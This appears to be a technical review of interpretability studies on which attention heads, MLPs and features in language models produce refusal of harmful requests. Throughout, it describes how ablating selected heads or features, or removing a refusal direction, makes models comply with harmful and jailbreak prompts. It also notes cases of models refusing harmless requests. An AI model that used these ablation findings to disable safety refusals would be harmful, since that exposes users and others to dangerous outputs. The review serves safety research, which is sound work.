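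In a final experiment, the researchers trained the models to refuse harmful requests while changing only the weights of the selected neurons or, for comparison, of an equal number of random neurons. Averaged over four training runs, harmful compliance in Llama fell from 50.3% to 5.5% with the selected neurons and to 20.3% with random ones. It fell from 34.0% to 11.3% and 19.8% respectively in Qwen, and from 39.6% to 5.4% and 12.6% in Mistral. Training the selected neurons reduced compliance more in all three models, but training random neurons achieved about 60% to 80% of that reduction.

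## Other evidence that refusal depends on groups of heads

Chu and colleagues' third premise is that refusal depends on interacting heads. GOSV and SafeSeek don't establish this, because neither study measured interactions. Other researchers have studied refusal without a joint search, by measuring what single heads write, ablating ranked groups of heads or swapping outputs between prompts. Their results could support several arrangements of heads, and ablating one head would have a different effect in each.

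| Arrangement | Effect on refusal | Effect on the other heads |
|---|---|---|
| A few dominant heads | Large | Little or none |
| Many heads that add up | Small | Little or none |
| Chained heads | Large | A later head writes less of the refusal signal |
| Redundant heads | Small or none | Another head takes over, or was already sufficient |

A weak effect on refusal fits both redundant heads and heads that simply add up, so it isn't evidence of an interaction.

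### One direction, many contributors

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests. Removing the part of every token's vector that lay along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

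It may seem to follow that refusal has a simple, concentrated cause. But the refusal score, meaning how far the stream points along the direction, is a total. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction with length one, $x_0$ the token's original vector, $o_h$ the output of head $h$ and $m_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$, then

$$\hat{r} \cdot x = \hat{r} \cdot x_0 + \sum_h \hat{r} \cdot o_h + \sum_l \hat{r} \cdot m_l$$

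Hundreds of heads can contribute to this sum without changing what the others write. Removing the direction deletes all their contributions at once, so the experiment cannot show how many heads contributed or whether they depended on each other.

The size of each term also doesn't show whether one head depends on another. Suppose an early head E and a later head L together bring the refusal score to 4 in each of two models. In one model the heads work independently, while in the other L writes its signal only if E triggers it.

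| | Independent heads | Chained heads |
|---|---|---|
| E writes along the direction | 2 | 0.1 |
| L writes along the direction | 2 | 3.9 |
| Score lost by ablating E | 2 | 4 |
| Score lost by ablating L | 2 | 3.9 |
| Score lost by ablating both | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | 0 | −3.9 |

In the chained model, ranking heads by what each one writes would put E near the bottom. Ablating heads one at a time would identify E, because ablating it removes the whole score.

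A model can have a refusal direction without having attention heads. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) finds one in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which moves information between tokens with a selective scan instead of attention. Amplifying the direction whenever a probe detected a harmful request reduced compliance with one type of adversarial prompt from 98.0% to 5.0%, and with another from 81.5% to 30.0%.

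### A few strong heads or many weak ones

The best evidence for dominant heads still comes from Zhou and colleagues, who raised compliance in Llama-2-7b-chat above 50% by flattening a single head per request. Other studies attribute less importance to any one head.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured how strongly individual heads in OLMo-3 write to the roughly 13-dimensional part of the residual stream where the model decides whether to refuse. The leading head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' specific effect, the top ten account for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. On average, the second to tenth heads add about 3.7 percentage points each, and the next 57 add about 0.6 each. MLPs contribute 38% of everything written at the decision site. No small group of heads accounts for the decision alone. These shares are consistent with the heads making separate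 contributions that add up, but they don't show whether ablating several heads together has the effect that their separate scores predict.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports a similar distribution in three models, with most heads contributing weakly to the refusal directions and a relatively small subset contributing strongly. The paper explicitly leaves open what interactions between components might add.

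In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), replacing a single head's output had almost no effect on refusal. The experiment paired a prompt that the model refused with one that it answered, then replaced one head's output at the last token of the refused prompt with that head's output from the answered prompt. Each of the three strongest heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. None of the 15 heads tested reversed any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests. The paper concludes from this that refusal depends on distributed circuits that span several layers.

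This may be right, but ten harmful requests are a small sample. A head that could reverse a quarter of such refusals would have a 6% chance of reversing none of the ten. Counting reversed decisions also misses heads that lower the refusal score without taking it below the threshold. Even with a larger sample, single-head tests would not show whether the distributed heads were redundant or merely numerous.

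*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* argues that safety behaviour is concentrated in a few heads. For each request, it ranks heads by how much they write along the refusal direction, then ablates them starting with the highest-ranked. It tests this on 50 harmful requests and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Ablating a moderate number of heads considerably increased harmful replies. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a request when intact but answered it with 50 of its 1,024 heads ablated. Several heads in Llama-2-7b-chat ranked near the top for all 50 requests.

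Fifty heads are "a few" only relative to the whole model. The ranking also uses the absolute size of each head's contribution, so a head that works against refusal can rank as high as one that promotes it. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the share of evasive replies, which typically said that the model was not sure what the user meant, rose from zero with 50 heads ablated to 46% with 200. The paper attributes these replies to uncertainty or incoherence, not to a recovery of safety. It doesn't compare the joint effect of the 50 heads with the sum of their separate effects, so the result supports the view that refusal is concentrated in a small share of heads but provides little evidence about whether those heads interact.

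### More than one kind of refusal

Several later studies, cited in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that refusal occupies a subspace with more than one dimension rather than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks refusal directions into features, some common to all categories of refusal and others specific to one.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examines whether two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT use separate heads throughout, or whether separate heads recognise the requests but feed a shared refusal mechanism. It uses two components of the refusal direction. Amplifying one made the model respond to ordinary prompts by writing about content safety, and amplifying the other made it deflect them. Ablating a component at a middle layer mainly affected the kind of refusal associated with it. The paper concludes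 that two distinct circuits are more likely than a shared one, although the separation was weaker at a later layer.

If this is correct, the two circuits are not redundant, because they perform different functions. But a researcher who searched for heads using a mixture of requests would collect both circuits in one set. That set would be large even if each request depended on only a few heads, and its heads wouldn't necessarily work together on any single request.

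Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) starts from the observation that models can represent content relevant to their policies and still respond to it differently, so a model could recognise a harmful request without refusing it. Some heads might therefore detect harm and pass that information to others that turn it into a refusal.

### Detection heads and refusal heads

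*How to Make LLMs Safer?* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2025), a workshop paper from a different group than the one behind GOSV, proposed such a division between detection heads, which react to harmful prompts, and refusal heads, which make the model more likely to refuse. Strengthening both kinds in a Llama 3 model raised the share of safe replies from 77% to 99% for one type of adversarial prompt and from 15% to 99% for another. These gains show that the heads can influence refusal, but not that one kind depends on the other.

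The same researchers tested this dependence in *From Detection to Refusal*, with six models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of requests that were identical except for the wording that made one of them harmful. A detection head should attend more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. Its score is

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(A^{h}_{\text{harm}}(t) - A^{h}_{\text{neutral}}(t)\right)\right]$$

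where $T$ contains the positions at which the two requests differ, and $A^h(t)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the last token to position $t$. A head that gives the harmful word a weight of 0.30 and its replacement 0.05 would score 0.25 on that pair. The researchers identified refusal heads differently, by how strongly each head wrote along the refusal direction while the model generated a refusal.

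They then zeroed the top detection heads and measured the refusal heads' contribution. It fell steadily as they ablated more detection heads, but hardly changed when they ablated the same number of random heads. Ablating MLP neurons that write along the refusal direction reduced the contribution even more. The first stage therefore influences the second, as a chain requires, but removing the first stage weakens the second without eliminating its contribution.

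In a second experiment, the researchers estimated how much of the signal passes through the detection heads by swapping only those heads' outputs between the two requests in a pair. The table shows how much of the normal difference in the refusal heads' contribution each swap accounted for. The last column is the second figure minus the first.

| Model | Harmless output inserted into the harmful run | Harmful output inserted into the harmless run | Difference in points |
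|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | 17.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 30.3% | 65.5% | 35.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | 36.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | 40.3 |

In five of the models, the detection heads account for a substantial part of the refusal heads' response. Llama 3 is an exception, and the paper suggests that its signal may be more spread out or may partly bypass the detection heads.

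The difference between the two swaps measures an interaction, although the paper doesn't calculate it. In Llama-2-7b-chat, removing the detection heads' signal reduces the response by 30.3%. With only that signal present, the model still produces 65.5% of the response, so removing everything else reduces it by 34.5%. The two losses add up to 64.8%, but removing both eliminates the whole response. The remaining 35.2% is a positive interaction, as with redundant heads.

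So the detection heads pass information to the refusal heads, but some of that information also reaches the refusal heads by other routes. The same pattern appears in all six models, though weakly in Guanaco. The pattern might not come from backup heads, because two ordinary contributions would also look partly redundant if the refusal heads' response levels off once the signal is strong enough.

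*From Detection to Refusal* also compares strengthening each kind of head separately with strengthening both together. It concludes that robustness comes from coordinated interactions, because strengthening several components gave larger gains. But the joint gain would also be larger than either separate gain if the two added up. The next table compares the joint gain with the sum of the separate gains, using the paper's rates of safe replies to prompts from two attack methods, GCG and ADV-LLM. All figures are increases in percentage points.

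| Model | GCG, sum of separate gains | GCG, joint gain | ADV-LLM, sum of separate gains | ADV-LLM, joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45 | 27 | 63 | 75 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 33 | 32 | 116 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 | 46 | 24 | 39 |
| Guanaco-7B | 14 | 24 | 23 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 29 | 2 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73 | 40 | 49 | 11 |

With GCG prompts, the gain from strengthening both kinds of head exceeds the sum of the separate gains only in Guanaco. With ADV-LLM prompts, it does so in four models, by 7 to 15 points. Some of the shortfalls occur because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Llama 3, for example, started at 72% on GCG prompts, so it could gain at most 28 points. This limit doesn't explain the result for Qwen3 on ADV-LLM prompts, where strengthening the detection heads alone raised the rate from 8% to 50%, but strengthening both kinds raised it only to 19%. In repeated tests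 with GCG prompts, the rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points, so the smaller differences could be noise. There is no consistent evidence in these figures that the two kinds of head reinforce each other.

### A trigger that writes almost nothing

*How Alignment Routes* describes heads that more closely match the invented heads E and L. It examines refusals of harmful requests and political censorship in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each model, a head in an intermediate layer, which the paper calls a gate, starts the process, and later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen the refusal signal. Knocking out the gate suppressed most of the tested contributions from later heads in all three models, which is direct evidence that some heads trigger others downstream.

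In Qwen3-8B, the gate accounts for less than 1% of the output if we count only what each head adds directly to the model's next-token scores, so a researcher who ranked heads this way would almost certainly miss it. Ablating the gate alone does reveal its influence on later heads, so this result doesn't show that a joint search needs to replace local attribution. The paper found the gate by combining several kinds of test. It also screened nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and identified candidates for similar gates, but did not establish that they do the same job.

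The second stage of a chain does not have to consist of heads. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) proposes that attention detects harmful content and MLPs write the refusal signal. Replacing the attention output with its output from another prompt changed the final refusal signal in the expected direction. However, the MLP in the same layer did not show a comparable response, so the paper claims only that attention influences the process as a whole, and that the response may be spread over several later MLPs. A joint search restricted to heads could find only the attention part of this mechanism.

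### Heads that suppress refusal

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, provide evidence of opposing heads. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin and colleagues used their refusal probe to track the predicted probability of refusal through the whole chain of thought. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, this probability stayed high for most of the chain, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which the researchers call the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

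To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave the probe each head's output separately. A small fraction of heads had strongly negative scores, which means they pushed the model away from refusing. The researchers then ablated the most negative heads together. Ablating 3% of heads could bring harmful compliance below 10%. Two of the models in the study, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, originally complied with about 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench requests. Ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score.

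These results show that a group of heads can suppress refusal, but Yin and colleagues did not measure interactions within the group. Several heads that each suppress refusal independently would produce the same result. The researchers also rescaled the model's activations after each ablation to keep their overall size stable, which may have strengthened the remaining heads. They acknowledge that self-repair limits what ablation can show.

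Other heads in reasoning models support refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that leaving a reply's reasoning section empty makes refusal more likely, and identifies heads that attend strongly to this empty section. Intervening on these heads lowered a probe's refusal score. A method that ignores the sign of a head's effect on refusal could list them together with the heads that suppress refusal as "safety heads", although ablating the two groups has opposite effects.

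A different kind of opposition occurs when a model has to do something incompatible with refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which the model has to answer with a single letter. In a Llama model, ablating the heads that produce the letter raised the estimated probability of refusal from about 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the letter-producing heads raised the probability of refusal by less.

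The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making a letter less likely makes other tokens more likely, including the first word of a refusal. The experiment therefore shows competition between two outputs, which could occur without any interaction between the letter heads and the refusal heads.

### Dormant refusal features

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of redundancy in refusal. The paper studies Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the residual stream as a combination of many features, most of which are inactive at any given time. These features do not correspond one-to-one with heads, because many heads and MLPs can contribute to the same feature and a single head can contribute to many.

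For each harmful request, Prakash and colleagues found a set of features close to the refusal direction such that ablating them together made the model comply. They then used a greedy procedure to remove features that seemed unnecessary. Across all requests, this left 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Of these, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the requests for which the procedure had selected them.

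Leaving these inactive features out of the ablation made it much less effective. The number of requests on which it worked fell from about 600 of 861 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features switches on dormant ones, which then help maintain refusal. Ablating a feature that is already at zero should have no effect by itself, so the extra 230 or so requests in Llama are a measured positive interaction. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of random active features, which worked on no requests in Llama and five in Gemma.

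This is harder to interpret because of where the dormant features became active. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at the fixed tokens of the chat format, about 97% of those at the marker that opens the text. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at this first marker doesn't depend on what the user asks. Features that switch on there are responding to the ablation and cannot be backup detectors of harmful content. They might still push the model towards refusing in general. In Gemma, amplifying the dormant features made the model call harmless activities dangerous and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss them. Llama showed only hints of this.

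Prakash and colleagues also looked for interactions with a factorisation machine, a statistical model that predicts an outcome from feature activations $x_i$ and their products:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Each feature has a weight $w_i$ and a short vector $v_i$. The dot product of two features' vectors determines how those features interact in the prediction. The researchers trained this model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, which it did with 98% accuracy, then looked for features whose vectors resembled those of features they had already found. Ablating only the additional features made Llama comply with 330 of 372 requests. Features chosen by a linear classifier, which has no interaction terms, worked on only 101 of the 861 requests.

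The researchers interpret the comparison as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. But the interaction terms describe how activations predict whether a request is harmful, not the effect of ablating two features together. The factorisation machine also had an advantage, because the researchers used it to search for features similar to ones already known to affect refusal, but ranked the linear classifier's features only by their weights.

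A separate test measured dependence between the two groups of features. In Llama, ablating the additional features switched off 12% of the active original ones and reduced the activation of the rest by 81%. This looks more like a chain than redundancy, because backup features would become more active when the others were ablated. In Gemma, the same ablation switched off only 3% of the original features, and the others kept their strength. The two models may organise refusal differently, though the features depend on the autoencoders as well as on the models.

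*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* gives weak evidence of redundancy among heads. Some early heads respond to ordinary harmful requests but barely respond when the request is disguised, while heads in the middle layers stay active. Ablating the middle group considerably weakened the model's internal signal of harmfulness. The model thus has more than one source of this signal, but adversarial prompts can still prevent a refusal while part of the signal survives. Establishing redundancy would require ablating each group separately and then both together.

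### Spreading refusal over more heads

Training may affect how concentrated refusal is. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) examines how different training methods affect refusal circuits, and allows for circuits in which MLPs matter more than heads. It first selects a few heads by estimating the effect of each one separately, so it could miss redundant heads.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* tries to spread refusal across more heads. Huang and colleagues further trained four chat models on their own replies to harmful requests while randomly switching off heads in every layer. Because different heads were off each time, the models had to learn to refuse without relying on particular ones. The researchers also trained the models on replies to harmless instructions, with all heads active, to preserve their other abilities.

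After this training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as the researchers ablated the top-ranked heads. They also tested the models with four types of adversarial prompt. The table gives the range of harmful-compliance rates across these prompt types, the rate at which each model refused harmless requests that look harmful, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU.

| Model | Harmful compliance, before → after | Refusal of harmless requests, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
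|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 38–100% → 0–0.7% | 79.1% → 81.1% | 46.4% → 45.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100% → 0–1.3% | 62.6% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 63.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100% → 0–2% | 54.3% → 54.2% | 54.2% → 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100% → 0.7–21% | 14.5% → 13.3% | 69.9% → 70.0% |

The gains in robustness are large, and the loss in performance on standard tests appears small. Across seven tests, the largest drop was about 2.5 points, for Llama-2-7b-chat on a set of science questions. Refusals of harmless requests rose only in Llama-2-7b-chat, by 2 points, so general over-refusal does not explain the low compliance rates.

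However, the main results do not include models that received the same additional training with all heads active. The extra refusal training could itself account for some of the improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching off heads. The results also don't show whether refusal now depends on many heads that each contribute a little or on redundant heads that can replace each other. If the heads are redundant, this training would make refusal more robust and also make the heads responsible for it harder to find by ablating one head at a time.
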